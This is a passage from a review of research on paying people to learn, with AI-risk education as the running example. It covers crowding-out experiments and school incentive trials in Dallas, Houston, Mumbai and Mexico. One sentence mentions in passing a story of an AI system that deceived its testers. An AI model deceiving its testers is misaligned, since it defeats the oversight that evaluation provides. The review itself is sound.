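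The drop disappeared too fast to be a lasting change in how people saw maths. Goswami and Urminsky think people may simply have wanted a rest after working harder than usual, and several variations fit this explanation. An easy break after the paid round removed the drop. Payment for watching videos, which takes no effort, caused no drop. If payment weakened interest, videos should have suffered more than maths, since they were presumably more enjoyable. Higher pay for maths caused no immediate drop either, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger rewards feel more controlling. This last result doesn't fit tiredness perfectly, since people who earned more had at least as much reason to want a rest.

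Still, a maths problem offered as an alternative to a video is more like the dull tasks in the earlier reviews than like a favourite hobby. The results are good evidence that payment needn't put off people who were only mildly interested to begin with, but they don't explain why children who loved drawing were still drawing less a week or more later.

Huffman and Bognanno found the opposite pattern over time among 39 people hired to promote a phone payment service at a street festival. Everyone earned $18 an hour. For one hour, 20 of them also earned $5 for each visitor they persuaded to sign up by text message. They signed up more people than the others during that hour, but after the bonus ended their results declined and eventually fell below the other group's. The decline came after a rest break, and the workers' answers to a later survey gave little sign that tiredness caused it. Some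 said they had lost motivation, though a minority said they had gained it. The two groups worked on different blocks of the same street on a single afternoon, so differences in the crowd may explain part of the result.

Studies over months are more reassuring. Goswami reviewed 18 field studies on subjects such as education, smoking, weight loss and exercise. After a temporary payment, people did no worse than those who had no offer in any of the studies, and they did modestly better in some. Most of these studies tracked behaviour, which can hold steady for a while even if motivation has started to weaken. Sen, Huffman and colleagues (2017), in *Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation for Weight Loss?*, therefore measured motivation directly in two workplace trials with 237 employees in total. In one, employees could earn $100 for each month they met their target, or share $500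 with the successful members of a group of five. In the other, they could deposit their own money and get it back if they stayed on target, in some cases with a matching payment from their employer. The employees' answers to a standard questionnaire about their reasons for losing weight hardly changed during the six months of incentives or in the three months afterwards.

Losing weight benefits the person who does it, and these employees were already highly motivated before they were offered money. Learning to spot a cloned voice also benefits the learner, but studying the more distant risks of AI depends more on curiosity or a sense of duty. The trials also relied on questionnaires, and payment affects what people say about their interest less than it affects what they later choose to do.

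### Whether money helps people remember

Payment could also affect how well people remember what they study. Kou Murayama and Christof Kuhbandner (2011) showed people a mix of trivia questions that most people find interesting or boring, along with the answers, and offered money to some participants. They tested memory for the answers either right away or a week later. The money made no difference on the immediate test. On the later test, it improved memory for the answers to boring questions but not to interesting ones.

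A sponsor who tested people only on the day of the course would miss this benefit, although the main concern about payment is that its benefits fade with time. Like the experiments on free choice, the result suggests that payment helps most when interest is low and does little for a curious person who would have remembered the answer anyway. However, this experiment, like Roediger and Karpicke's, tested only recall, and only up to a week later.

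In a course on AI risk, how interesting the material is may matter as much as who is taking the course. Even an enthusiast may find the duties in an AI law tedious but be fascinated by a story of an AI system that deceived its testers. The trivia result would support paying that person to learn the law but not to read the story.

### Payment for civic acts

Some people would study AI risk out of public duty, which is not why people solve puzzles. The best-known evidence that money can weaken such a motive comes from Switzerland. In 1993, when the authorities were considering a site for nuclear waste, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of the proposed community whether they would accept it, and 51% said yes. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if the national parliament also paid every resident a yearly sum, ranging from about $2,000 to $6,500. Support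 fell to 25%. To check whether residents were holding out for more, the researchers raised the offer to those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind.

The payment was hypothetical and was for living near something that most people fear. Residents could easily have taken it as a bribe or as a sign that the site was dangerous, although few told the researchers that a bigger payment meant a bigger risk. People offered $40 to study AI wouldn't have to accept a danger, but they could still see the money as a bribe if it came from an AI company or a campaign group that wanted them to reach a particular view.

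Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors would discourage people who give blood to help others. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) tested this by inviting 262 Swedish students to take the health examination required of new donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when they would be paid about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the $7 to charity. Payment had no clear effect on men. The women's responses suggest that they objected to being seen, or seeing themselves, as people who do it for the money. A sponsor who pays people to learn about AI could add a charity option at little cost.

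Larger studies of actual donations had different results. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed field studies of 19 kinds of reward for giving blood and found that 18 increased donations. In their own experiment with the American Red Cross, gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 brought in more donors, and larger cards brought in more than smaller ones. Some of these people would otherwise have given blood elsewhere or at another time, but the researchers found no long-term effect in either direction. The Swedish study had a small sample and measured whether people agreed to an examination after a letter from a university, not whether they gave blood, so the field studies are probably the better guide to whether a moderate reward would keep the public away.

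The most thorough search for side effects of payment comes from research on vaccination. In a Swedish trial in 2021, an offer of about $24 raised the share of people who took a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine by roughly four percentage points. Florian Schneider and colleagues (2023) then used national vaccination records and surveys to look for harm. They found no fall in later vaccination, trust, moral attitudes or how safe people thought vaccines were, and the study was large enough to rule out even small negative effects. They again found no harm when they told Americans about similar payments by US states. But a vaccination takes a few minutes and hardly anyone enjoys it, so the trial tested whether payment damages duty and trust, and it provides little evidence about curiosity.

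The newest experiment, *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (Lancker, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), tests more directly whether payment weakens duty. In it, 2,058 people in rural Senegal played two games in which they divided money between themselves and a local mosque, clinic or school. In the plain game they started with 1,200 CFA francs, about $2 or half a day's farm wage. In the bonus game they started with 1,000 francs and received another 200 if they donated at least 200. People who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs in the plain game could give the same amount in the bonus game and keep just as much for themselves, so the bonus gave them no financial reason to change their donation. Yet they gave an average of 441 francs in the plain game and 386 in the bonus game, or 13% less.

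The drop may be smaller than that. Interviewers were supposed to toss a coin to decide which game came first, but 69% of participants played the plain game first, so some interviewers probably skipped the toss. Because people also tended to give less in whichever game came second, this imbalance exaggerated the drop. When Lancker and colleagues adjust for this, the drop is 36 francs, or about 8%. Another possible explanation for the drop is that people give away a fixed share of the cash in front of them, since average donations were about 40% of the maximum in both games. Lancker and colleagues answer that the drop should then have appeared in either order, but it was large only when people played without a bonus first.

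The researchers found larger drops in giving among the most generous donors. They conclude that payment does most harm where people have already been giving voluntarily, and they warn against introducing it there. Some of the drop among generous donors would happen without any crowding out, because people who give an unusually large amount in one game tend to give a more ordinary amount in the next. The loss may not last, since people who played the bonus game first didn't give much less than others once the bonus was gone.

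The size of a payment also matters, but researchers disagree about how. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found that people paid a small commission to collect charitable donations collected less than unpaid volunteers, and that a larger commission made up most of the difference. This fits the prediction that a small payment can make people look less generous without being large enough to compensate them for it. In the Red Cross trial, however, even $5 helped.

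### Curious and indifferent learners

The risk of crowding out is highest for people who already follow AI closely or attend public meetings about it without pay, because they have interest or civic pride to lose. Both camps of reviewers came to regard a promised payment for attendance as harmful when the activity is enjoyable. Stopping the payment without warning, or telling most participants that they had failed, would be worse. The loss might still be small. People who have read about AI for years already know how interesting it is, and they will keep hearing about it in the news, at work and from friends after the payments end, which was not true of a block puzzle in a laboratory.

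Most of these conditions are missing for people who have never cared about AI. They have little interest to lose, and when tasks were dull, payment either made no difference to how much people chose to do them afterward or slightly increased it. These results give little support to Bénabou and Tirole's worry that newcomers will take an offer of money as a sign that the subject is boring. But people could judge most of those tasks for themselves within minutes, which isn't true of AI risk.

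The net effect of payment therefore depends a good deal on who signs up. Suppose that keen people read about AI for an average of 60 minutes a week, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and that payment later reduces this by 0.21 standard deviations, the figure for college students who received rewards for taking part. Each keen person then reads 8.4 minutes less a week. If 10 of 100 participants are keen, the group loses 84 minutes a week, which the 90 newcomers can offset by each reading one minute more. If the sponsor advertises on a podcast about AI and 90 of the 100 are keen, the group loses 756 minutes a week, and each of the 10 newcomers would have to read about an hour and a quarter more to offset it.

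A sponsor can't easily avoid this by paying only people who aren't interested in the subject. Once the rule was known, enthusiasts would have a reason to hide their interest, and those who were honest would see others paid for what they had been doing for free. Surprise rewards are more promising for enthusiasts, who will take part without being recruited. In the experiments, unexpected rewards did not measurably reduce people's interest.

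## School and university trials of paying students

The experiments on crowding out mostly measured whether people chose to continue a task. School trials last longer, with payments over weeks or months, and they measure what pupils have learned. The most useful ones include an unpaid test, because a higher score on a paid test may only mean that pupils tried harder on it. A few also test pupils a year after the last payment, late enough to show whether the learning lasted.

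### Fryer's trials in four cities

Between 2007 and 2009, the economist Roland Fryer ran trials in public schools in Dallas, New York, Chicago and Washington, DC. He randomly chose which volunteer schools would pay their pupils and used the rest for comparison. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2010) describes all four trials, which covered 261 schools and about 38,000 pupils.

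In Dallas, second graders earned $2 for each book they read, up to 20 books a semester. To be paid, a child had to score at least 80% on a short computer quiz about the book, with no second attempt. The average child earned about $14 over the year. At the end of the year, children in regular classes took an unpaid reading test in English, and those in bilingual classes took a different one in Spanish. On the English test, the offer of money raised reading comprehension by 0.18 standard deviations (SD), enough to put the average child ahead of about 57% of children in the comparison schools. On the Spanish test, it lowered comprehension by 0.20 SD. Children who took the Spanish test had read about 40% of their paid books in English, so the scheme may have drawn them away from Spanish, the language of most of their lessons.

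A trial in New York paid fourth and seventh graders for their scores on ten tests during the year. A perfect score on a test earned a fourth grader $25 and a seventh grader $50, and lower scores earned proportionally less. The average seventh grader made about $232. The payments made no clear difference to scores on the state's own tests, which were unpaid. Pupils took those tests in January and March, before the scheme ended, but the seventh graders also did slightly worse than the comparison group in maths on a paid test in June.

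Ninth graders in Chicago earned money every five weeks for their grades in five subjects, at $50 for an A, $35 for a B and $20 for a C. They received half immediately, and the other half was due when they graduated. The average pupil earned $696. Paid pupils' grades were 0.09 SD higher than the comparison group's, and they passed about half a course more, though both differences could be due to chance. The two groups scored about the same on an unpaid college-readiness test about four months after the trial ended. The test was only loosely related to what the pupils had studied in class, so it might have missed some learning.

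In Washington, pupils in grades six to eight earned $2 a day for each of five things: attendance, good behaviour and three more that their school chose, typically homework, classwork and wearing a uniform. The average pupil earned $533 in the year. Reading scores rose by 0.15 SD and maths scores by 0.11, but either gain could have been due to chance.

### Why Fryer's two papers reached different conclusions

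From these results, Fryer concluded in a 2010 working paper that paying for inputs raises achievement and paying for outputs does not. The version published in 2011 under the same title instead reports that the average effect on state tests was "statistically zero" in each of its three cities. The evidence had hardly changed, but the published version leaves out Washington and combines the two Dallas tests. The gain among Dallas children tested in English and the loss among those tested in Spanish then nearly cancel out, leaving an average effect on reading of 0.01 SD. In the working paper, Fryer had kept the two tests apart because their scores were spread too differently to combine.

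Reporting the tests separately is more useful to a sponsor, since an average of 0.01 describes neither group of children. But it also shows that the Dallas program succeeded with only one of the two groups. The Washington results, the other support for the 2010 conclusion, are weaker still. The gains there appear only after Fryer adjusts for differences between the paid and unpaid schools. Without the adjustment, paid pupils did slightly worse than unpaid pupils in both subjects. The random draw had left the groups unbalanced because there were only 34 schools, and Fryer calls the sensitivity of the result "troubling".

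The 2011 article also doesn't prove that payment had no effect. Fryer designed the trials to detect effects of 0.15 SD or more, so a smaller gain could easily have gone undetected. In Dallas, where the incentives cost about $14 per child, such a gain would still have been good value.

Both versions include interviews that may explain why paying for scores did so little in New York. After each test, researchers asked a small group of pupils how they could earn more next time. The pupils suggested reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers. None of them mentioned studying the textbook, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. Yet they were very keen on the money. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously to take the paid tests every day. A pupil in Chicago had tried harder but gave up because "classes were still hard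 after I tried doing my homework".

An adult who wants Caplan's $1,000 could have the same problem. There are thousands of articles, videos and podcasts about AI risk, their quality is very uneven, and the person may have little idea which would help. Paying people to take particular lessons removes that difficulty, but only if the sponsor has chosen good ones.

Fryer also considers three other explanations: pupils may be unable to make themselves study for a test five weeks away, they may need better teaching as well as more effort, or they may think test scores are mostly luck. His trials can't show which is right. The children in Dallas were several years younger than those in Chicago, earned far less, and took different tests. Any of these differences could explain why one trial seemed to work and the other didn't.

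### Paying for lessons or for scores

A fairer comparison offers both kinds of payment to similar pupils who have the same lessons. Hirshleifer (2021), in *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?*, did this in 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune, where pupils in grades four to six learned maths on tablets. Each lesson had videos and practice questions, with a worked answer after each mistake. Pupils finished the main part by getting eight of the last ten questions right at the first attempt. After about six weeks of lessons, each class took a test, and another a few days later.

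Some classes earned points for working through the lessons, some earned points for correct answers on the first test, and some earned nothing. Pupils could exchange their points for goods such as erasers and chess sets, worth up to about 200 rupees. Everyone knew the rules from the start, so those paid for the test had as much time to prepare as the others. On the second test, for which nobody earned anything, pupils paid for lessons scored 0.58 SD higher than those paid nothing and 0.34 SD higher than those paid for test scores. Those paid for test scores scored 0.24 SD higher than the unpaid pupils, a difference that could be due to chance in most versions of the analysis.

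Paying for lessons was also better value. It cost about $0.32 in rewards to raise one pupil's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with $0.60 when paying for test scores. Hirshleifer had measured beforehand how strongly each pupil preferred an immediate reward to a later one, and paying for lessons worked especially well for impatient pupils. This supports Fryer's second explanation, although patient pupils also responded strongly.

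Hirshleifer's trial is better evidence for paying for inputs than Fryer's comparison between cities, but the input was unusual because pupils earned points for correct answers rather than for time spent on a tablet. Hirshleifer accepts that mastering a lesson could be called an intermediate output. The final test drew its questions from the same pools as the lessons, and pupils took it within days. The trial therefore supports paying people to master short lessons, but it provides little evidence about whether they could use the knowledge on a different kind of question six months later.

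A larger trial in England was less encouraging. Burgess, Metcalfe and Sadoff (2021), in *Understanding the response to financial and non-financial incentives in education*, studied 10,649 pupils in their last year of compulsory schooling, at 63 schools in very poor areas. In some schools, pupils could earn up to £80 every half-term: £30 for classwork, £30 for homework, £10 for attendance and £10 for conduct. The standard for classwork and homework depended on each pupil's own target grade. In other schools, pupils could earn a place on a trip, such as to a theme park. Pupils in the cash schools earned an average of £211 out of a possible £320. Neither reward made much difference to the average score in the national exams that followed.

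Burgess and colleagues then used machine learning to predict which pupils would respond. In the half with the highest predicted response, cash raised maths and science scores by about 0.15 SD. In maths, the most responsive pupils tended to have done worse in earlier tests. If half the pupils gained that much and the others were unaffected, the average gain would be about 0.075 SD, which even a large trial could miss if it assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils. Some of the others may also have lost ground. The exams already mattered a great deal to these pupils, so many probably had little effort to add. Few adults have a comparable reason to study AI risk, so a payment has more room to increase their effort.

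Attendance is the easiest input to count and the one Deliberation Day would pay for. In a trial summarised in Education Above All's *Student Incentive*, girls who could earn vouchers had attendance 8.3 percentage points higher than a comparison group, and their test scores rose. But giving families information about attendance raised it by 4.5 points and also raised test scores. A sponsor would need to try free information first, or at least alongside the money, to know what the money had added.

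### What pupils neglect when they are paid for one subject

The trial in Houston, Fryer's fifth city, tested payment for a single input on a much larger scale than those in Mumbai and Pune. *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2012) compared 25 elementary schools that paid fifth graders with 25 that did not. All 50 schools had software that set maths worksheets according to each child's weak points. In the paying schools, children earned $2 for each maths objective they mastered by completing a worksheet and then getting four out of five questions right on a short test. Parents also earned $2 per objective, plus $20 for each meeting with the teacher, and teachers earned a little for each meeting. Children and parents each received about $230 on average.

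The children responded to the money, mastering more than twice as many objectives as children in the other schools. When the researchers raised the payment without warning, from $2 to $4 for four weeks and later to $6 for one week, the average child went from about 2 objectives a week to 3.5 and then to nearly 6. But their scores on the state maths test, which they were not paid for, rose by only 0.08 SD. Part of the reason may be that the worksheets concentrated on three of the test's six sections. The gain was 0.14 SD in those sections and close to zero in the others.

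Their reading scores fell by about 0.08 SD, as much as their maths scores rose. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument predicts this when effort on a paid task takes time from an unpaid one. Children in the paying schools were more likely to say they preferred maths to reading, and their parents were more likely to ask about maths homework than about reading. The loss was concentrated among weaker pupils. In the fifth with the lowest earlier maths scores, reading fell by 0.17 SD and maths did not improve, while the top fifth gained 0.23 SD in maths and lost nothing in reading.

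Paying people to take a course on AI risk could have a similar drawback if, for example, they spent less time reading about other public questions.

### Prizes for high marks

Trials that pay for scores or grades have had mixed results. Eric Bettinger's *Paying to Learn* (2010) reports on a scheme in the small town of Coshocton, Ohio, that paid children in grades three to six for their test scores in five subjects. Maths scores rose by about 0.15 SD, but reading, science and social studies scores did not. Some of the maths gain may have come from children trying harder on the test. Hossain's *Is the learning crisis partly a motivation crisis?* reports that a cash offer in Dhaka raised scores by 0.45 SD, although it was made just before the test, when nobody had time to study.

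In Kenya, Michael Kremer, Edward Miguel and Rebecca Thornton evaluated scholarships for sixth-grade girls who scored in the top 15% of their district. Fryer reports that the scholarships raised girls' scores by 0.19 SD. Boys at the same schools were not eligible, but their scores rose by 0.08 SD. Perhaps the girls' effort led the boys to work harder, or the teachers worked harder. An adult who takes a paid quiz alone at home has no classmates or teacher to influence, although a paid discussion group might have a similar effect.

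In the newest university trial, offering students money lowered their scores. Campos-Mercade, Thiemann and Wengström (2025), in *Performance Incentives in Education*, offered money to some of the 425 students on an economics course at Lund University in Sweden. One group could earn about $220 for a C or better, another could earn about $440 for an A, and a third could choose between these offers. Students with an offer scored 0.20 SD lower on average than those without one. The group offered money only for an A did worst, scoring 0.30 SD lower than students without an offer. Students who chose their own offer also scored slightly lower than those without one, but that difference could be due to chance.

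Campos-Mercade and colleagues suspect that the offers changed students' goals. Before the draw, most students had set ambitious but realistic targets. Those who drew the offer for an A became more likely to aim for an A instead of a B or C, and students whose offer didn't match the one they had wanted scored 0.36 SD below the comparison group. The researchers had planned the overall comparison in advance, but the analysis of mismatched offers was exploratory and involved fewer students, so this plausible explanation still needs its own test. If it is right, Caplan's largest prize could discourage someone who might otherwise have been content with 70%. His smaller prizes would help only if people aimed for them.

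Reviews that combine many trials are a little more positive than Lund. *Effects of performance-based financial incentives on higher education students* (Lintner, 2024) pooled 18 randomized trials with 20,286 students. Payment increased the number of credits students earned, slightly improved their grades, and improved exam scores when it targeted a single subject. Larger payments did not work better than smaller ones. There was tentative evidence that when only a limited number of students could win, the benefits went mostly to those with above-average school grades, so Lintner recommends small rewards that many people can earn.

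The Lund result conflicts with Lintner's finding on single subjects, but one trial of 425 students can easily differ from an average, and Lund's target, which most students were unlikely to reach, made it a harsher test than many schemes. *How finance-based interventions can improve attainment at school for disadvantaged students* (See, Gorard and colleagues) concluded that the best evidence favoured paying students or families directly. However, a broader meta-analysis of pay and performance by Irsova and co-authors found that effects in field experiments were zero or tiny after correcting for selective publication. It would be unwise to expect a national programme to match the 0.58 SD effect from Mumbai and Pune.

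### What happened after the payments stopped

Most of these trials ended with the payments or soon after. The few that followed pupils for longer are more relevant to durable understanding than any laboratory experiment on crowding out, because pupils took ordinary tests with new questions, in several cases a year later. But pupils who had been paid for maths kept having maths lessons, whereas an adult who finishes a course on AI risk may never study the subject again. The pupils' later scores therefore reflect both what they remembered and how they worked in the following year.

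In Dallas, a year after the last $2 payment, the children who took the English test were 0.09 SD ahead in reading, about half the original gain. Fryer writes that they were "still significantly outperforming" the comparison group, but he also reports that the difference wasn't statistically significant, which is what his figures show. The loss among children tested in Spanish had disappeared. The paid children did no worse than the comparison group after the payments stopped. Benefits from smaller classes and preschool programmes often fade similarly, so the fading is not evidence that money is a particularly bad way to teach reading.

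*Do financial incentives crowd out intrinsic motivation to perform on standardized tests?* (List, Livingston and Neckermann, 2018) reports a trial that offered pupils, parents and tutors rewards for good scores on a practice test, but not on the state test it prepared pupils for. Scores rose substantially on the practice test but not on the state test, and there were signs that pupils had become less willing to try hard without a reward. A year later, however, the pupils who had been offered rewards did better on the same unpaid state test than pupils who had never had the offer.

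The rewards probably did help the pupils learn, since they were ahead a year later, but the pupils made less effort on an unpaid test that came soon after a paid one. List and colleagues describe the evidence for this explanation as suggestive. If it is right, an unpaid quiz on AI risk just after the last payment could make a course look less effective than it was, and the sponsor should test people again later.

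Steven Levitt, List and Sally Sadoff paid high-school freshmen each month for meeting a standard that covered attendance, behaviour, grades and test scores. The overall effect was modest, but pupils who had been close to meeting the standard gained a good deal and were still ahead of similar unpaid pupils a year after the payments ended. The advantage faded in a longer follow-up, so a sponsor who stopped testing after one year would have missed the decline.

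#### Lasting losses among weaker pupils

The Houston follow-up is the most worrying. A year after the last payment, the average maths score was 0.04 SD higher in the paying schools than in the others, a difference that could be due to chance, and the average reading score was still 0.07 SD lower. The maths average hides a large difference between the weakest and strongest pupils. Children who were in the bottom fifth before the scheme began were 0.22 SD behind similar children in the unpaid schools in maths and 0.17 SD behind in reading. Children in the top fifth were 0.14 SD ahead in maths and 0.10 SD ahead in reading, though both gains could be due to chance.

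The obvious suspect is crowding out, but the children's answers to a questionnaire about their interest hardly differed between paying and unpaid schools at the end of the paid year. (Fryer's earlier trials had also found almost no effect on interest, although many pupils in New York and Chicago didn't return the survey.) Fryer and colleagues think the weaker children instead learned something discouraging about themselves. In their model, a child is unsure how much her effort will achieve, and revises her belief when she sees the result:

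new belief = (1 − k) × old belief + k × result

Here k is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how unsure she was and how much luck affects results. If u is the variance of her original belief and n is the variance due to luck, k = u / (u + n).

Suppose a girl thinks an hour of maths practice will raise her score by 2 points, and that practice is worth the trouble if it adds at least 1.5. Without payment, she practises too little to find out whether she is right. When she is paid, she practises a lot and gains only half a point an hour. If k is 0.5, so that she weights her old belief and the new result equally, she now expects 1.25 points an hour and stops practising. A stronger classmate who gains 3 points an hour will revise his belief upwards and may practise more. If the girl also thinks people who are bad at maths are bad at school in general, she may give up on reading too.

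This fits the split between strong and weak pupils better than a general loss of interest does, but the evidence for it is indirect. The formal result applies to a second period in which the payment continues, whereas in Houston it stopped. Fryer and colleagues also compared children within the paying schools. Children whose state test scores were much lower than expected from their practice did 0.25 SD worse the next year than children who scored as expected, and those whose scores were much higher did 0.50 SD better. However, a child who scores higher than expected may just be good at maths, and would then do well the next year whatever she had concluded about herself. The researchers accept that they can't tell whether children changed their view of their own ability or of how much practice helps anyone.

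The weaker children may also have missed something they needed later. They spent a year on worksheets that covered parts of the maths course unevenly, and may have been less attentive in class. A child could have ended the year with the same score as before but a worse grasp of some basic topic, and then struggled in sixth grade. If so, the problem was the work the scheme paid for, and a better choice of lessons would prevent it.

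#### Attendance rewards in Ahmedabad

The second warning comes from a trial of non-cash rewards in India. *Unintended consequences of rewards for student attendance* (Visaria, Dehejia and colleagues, 2016) studied 68 third-grade classes in the slums of Ahmedabad. In some classes, each child who attended more than 85% of days over a 39-day period would get two pencils and an animal-shaped eraser. A wall chart showed every child's attendance. The scheme raised attendance by about 7 percentage points while it lasted.

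The researchers had made an unannounced visit early in the school year and looked separately at the quarter of children who were absent that day. Two months after the scheme ended, these children's attendance had fallen by 13.9 points compared with similar children in classes without a reward. In a test that March, they scored 0.59 SD lower than the same comparison group. Children who had been present at the first visit showed no harm to their attendance or test scores.

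The fall in attendance is less clear than it looks. At the two visits before anyone heard about the pencils, the often-absent children in the reward classes attended about 77% of the time, compared with 66% for their counterparts in other classes. Two months after the scheme, the figures were 65% and 69%. The 13.9 points are the difference between those changes, and most of it comes from the unusually high attendance the reward group happened to start with. Some of that lead would probably have disappeared anyway. There were also only 203 of these children, and a single absence is a rough sign of low motivation.

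The test scores are harder to dismiss, since the analysis accounted for the previous year's exam. A loss of 0.59 SD is far more than missing a few days of school could cause. The children did as well as others on simple questions but worse on many of the harder ones, which might mean they were less willing to persist. In interviews, they were also less optimistic that a child could succeed at a difficult sum. Visaria and colleagues can't separate the effect of the pencils from the effect of the wall chart, which let everyone see who had failed to earn them. In a course for adults, keeping progress records private would avoid exposing who had failed.

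#### Who gains and who loses over time

University trials show a similar split. Edwin Leuven, Hessel Oosterbeek and Bas van der Klaauw offered first-year economics students in Amsterdam €227 or €681 for passing all their first-year courses on time. The average effect was small because more able students earned more credits and weaker students earned fewer. Both the gains and the losses had grown after three years. In a 2020 study that Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite, paying students to reach a certain grade helped those just below it but did lasting harm to weaker students further away.

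The laboratory experiments suggested that payment is riskier for people who are already interested in a subject than for those who aren't. In these trials, the pupils who suffered lasting losses were those who started with low scores or poor attendance. Both findings can hold if payment can do harm in more than one way. It may lead enthusiasts to see a hobby as a job. People with little interest avoid that harm, but a struggling beginner may still work hard for the first time and conclude that it was no use.

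In Houston and Amsterdam, payment widened the gap between strong and weak students, whereas Somin hoped that prizes would narrow the gap in knowledge between rich and poor voters. In the English trial, weaker pupils responded most in maths, but the trial did not follow them beyond their exams. A sponsor of a paid course on AI risk would have good reason to begin with lessons that nearly everyone can master, pay for each one, and avoid a single pass mark. The follow-up should report results separately for people who knew little at the start, because in Houston the average maths score hardly changed, which hid the difference between strong and weak students.

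A disappointing quiz may discourage adults less than children, because adults probably have a more settled view of their own abilities. But an adult who has never tried to follow an argument about AI may be as unsure as a child whether she can, and nobody will make her attend another class if she decides she can't.

The table lists the trials with results from after the payments or rewards ended. Effects are in standard deviations unless otherwise stated, and brackets mark effects that could be due to chance.

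| Trial | Paid for | Effect while paid | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas (Fryer) | Books read | English reading test +0.18, Spanish −0.20 | After a year, English reading (+0.09), Spanish about 0 |
| Chicago (Fryer) | Course grades | Grades (+0.09) | After four months, about 0 on an unpaid test |
| Houston (Fryer and colleagues) | Maths objectives mastered | Maths +0.08, reading −0.08 | After a year, lowest fifth: maths −0.22, reading −0.17; highest fifth: maths (+0.14), reading (+0.10) |
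| Mumbai and Pune (Hirshleifer) | Maths lessons mastered | More effort on lessons | After a few days, +0.58 on an unpaid test |
| Mumbai and Pune (Hirshleifer) | Maths test scores | No clear rise in effort on lessons | After a few days, (+0.24) on an unpaid test |
| Practice-test rewards (List and colleagues) | Practice-test scores | Large gain on the paid test, none on the unpaid test | After a year, higher scores on the unpaid test |
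| Monthly standards (Levitt, List and Sadoff) | Attendance, behaviour, grades and test scores | Modest overall, larger for pupils near the standard | Gains near the standard lasted a year, then faded |
| Ahmedabad (Visaria and colleagues) | Attendance | Attendance +7 percentage points | Within two months, test scores −0.59 among often-absent pupils, no clear change among others |
| Amsterdam (Leuven and colleagues) | Passing all first-year courses | More credits for abler students, fewer for weaker ones | After three years, both effects larger |

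## When scores rise without understanding

A higher score on a paid test can overstate what people have learned, because they may try harder on the day, study only what the test covers, or cheat. Any of these could help explain why the pupils in List and colleagues' study gained more on the paid test than on the unpaid one.

### Trying harder on the day

Researchers can measure test effort separately from learning by announcing a reward just before a test, when it is too late to study. Levitt, List and colleagues did this in *The Behavioralist Goes to School* (2016) with more than 5,700 pupils in and around Chicago. The pupils were about to take routine computer tests that hardly anyone prepares for. Some learned that they would get $10 or $20 in cash right afterwards if they beat their previous score.

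Across the five sessions, the $20 offer raised scores by between 0.07 and 0.15 SD. The gain tended to be larger when pupils held the money during the test and had to give it back if they failed to improve. The researchers equate the effect with about five months of learning, though nobody had learned anything. The $10 offer worked in only one small district, and promising to pay the $20 a month later had no effect. The result also isn't fully reliable, because the rewards did almost nothing in the largest session, and Levitt and colleagues have "no compelling explanation" why.

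Gneezy, List and colleagues found a larger effect in *Measuring Success in Education* (2017). They gave pupils in the United States and Shanghai a 25-question maths test. Just before it began, they gave some American pupils $25 each and told them they would lose $1 for each wrong or missing answer. These pupils scored 0.20 to 0.23 SD higher than American pupils without the offer. A similar sum made no clear difference in Shanghai, probably because pupils there were already trying hard. Gneezy and colleagues found the same contrast in the 2019 published version, which includes a fourth Shanghai school.

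Without money, many American pupils stopped answering towards the end of the test. Offering them money raised the share of questions they attempted in the second half by about 10 percentage points. They also got more of their attempted answers right, so they weren't just guessing. Pupils who were far below the national average attempted more questions too, but hardly improved, presumably because they didn't know the material.

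Adults taking an unpaid online quiz about AI risk are probably more like the American pupils than the Shanghai ones. If money raised their effort as much as it raised the Americans', half of the 0.4 SD gain in the hypothetical trial of a thousand adults would come from extra effort rather than learning.

### Copying and narrow study in Mexico

The best evidence on cheating for money comes from *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers* (Behrman, Parker and colleagues, 2012), which reports a test of payments for maths scores between 2008 and 2011 in 88 Mexican high schools with more than 40,000 students. Only students could earn money in 20 schools, only maths teachers in another 20, and students, teachers and administrators in a further 20. The other 28 schools offered no payments. A tenth or eleventh grader who rose from the lowest of four levels to the next earned 4,000 pesos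 (about $360), and one who rose to the top level earned 15,000.

To prevent cheating, the organisers had an outside official supervise each class, and officials brought the test papers on the day and took every copy away afterwards. To see whether students had still copied, George Wesolowsky compared the answer sheets of every pair of students in a grade. His model estimated how often two students would give the same answers by chance, given each question's difficulty and each student's ability. Two good students will share many right answers, so shared wrong answers are more suspicious. When a pair matched too often, the researchers counted the student with the lower earlier maths score as the copier.

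In the first year, about 11% of eleventh graders copied in the schools that paid only students, compared with 4.5% in the unpaid schools. By the third year, the figures were about 20% and 5%. In the schools that paid only teachers, students copied about as rarely as in the unpaid schools.

Behrman and colleagues then corrected for copying by replacing each copier's score with the one expected from an unpaid student with the same earlier results. In a stricter check, they gave every copier a score that three-quarters of honest unpaid students had beaten. The table shows third-year gains over unpaid schools, in standard deviations. Gains in brackets could be due to chance.

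| Who earned money | Grade | Copiers | Uncorrected gain | Corrected | Harsher correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students only | 10 | 8% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Students only | 11 | 20% | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Students only | 12 | 18% | 0.42 | 0.23 | (0.13) |
| Students and staff | 10 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Students and staff | 11 | 24% | 1.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Students and staff | 12 | 15% | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

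Even the milder correction assumes that the money led to no learning among students who copied, which is probably too severe. But the method only detects students who copied from someone else in their grade, so it would miss a student who brought in notes.

Some of the gain that remains after correcting for copying may reflect test effort, because students in the unpaid schools had no reason to care about the test. Behrman and colleagues also correct for effort by assuming that the whole first-year gain from paying students was effort and that this effect stayed the same afterwards. For eleventh graders in schools that paid only students, the third-year gain of 0.51 SD falls to 0.25 after the correction for copying and to 0.12 after both corrections. Some real learning is still plausible, since students in these schools reported spending 12 to 24 minutes more a week studying maths.

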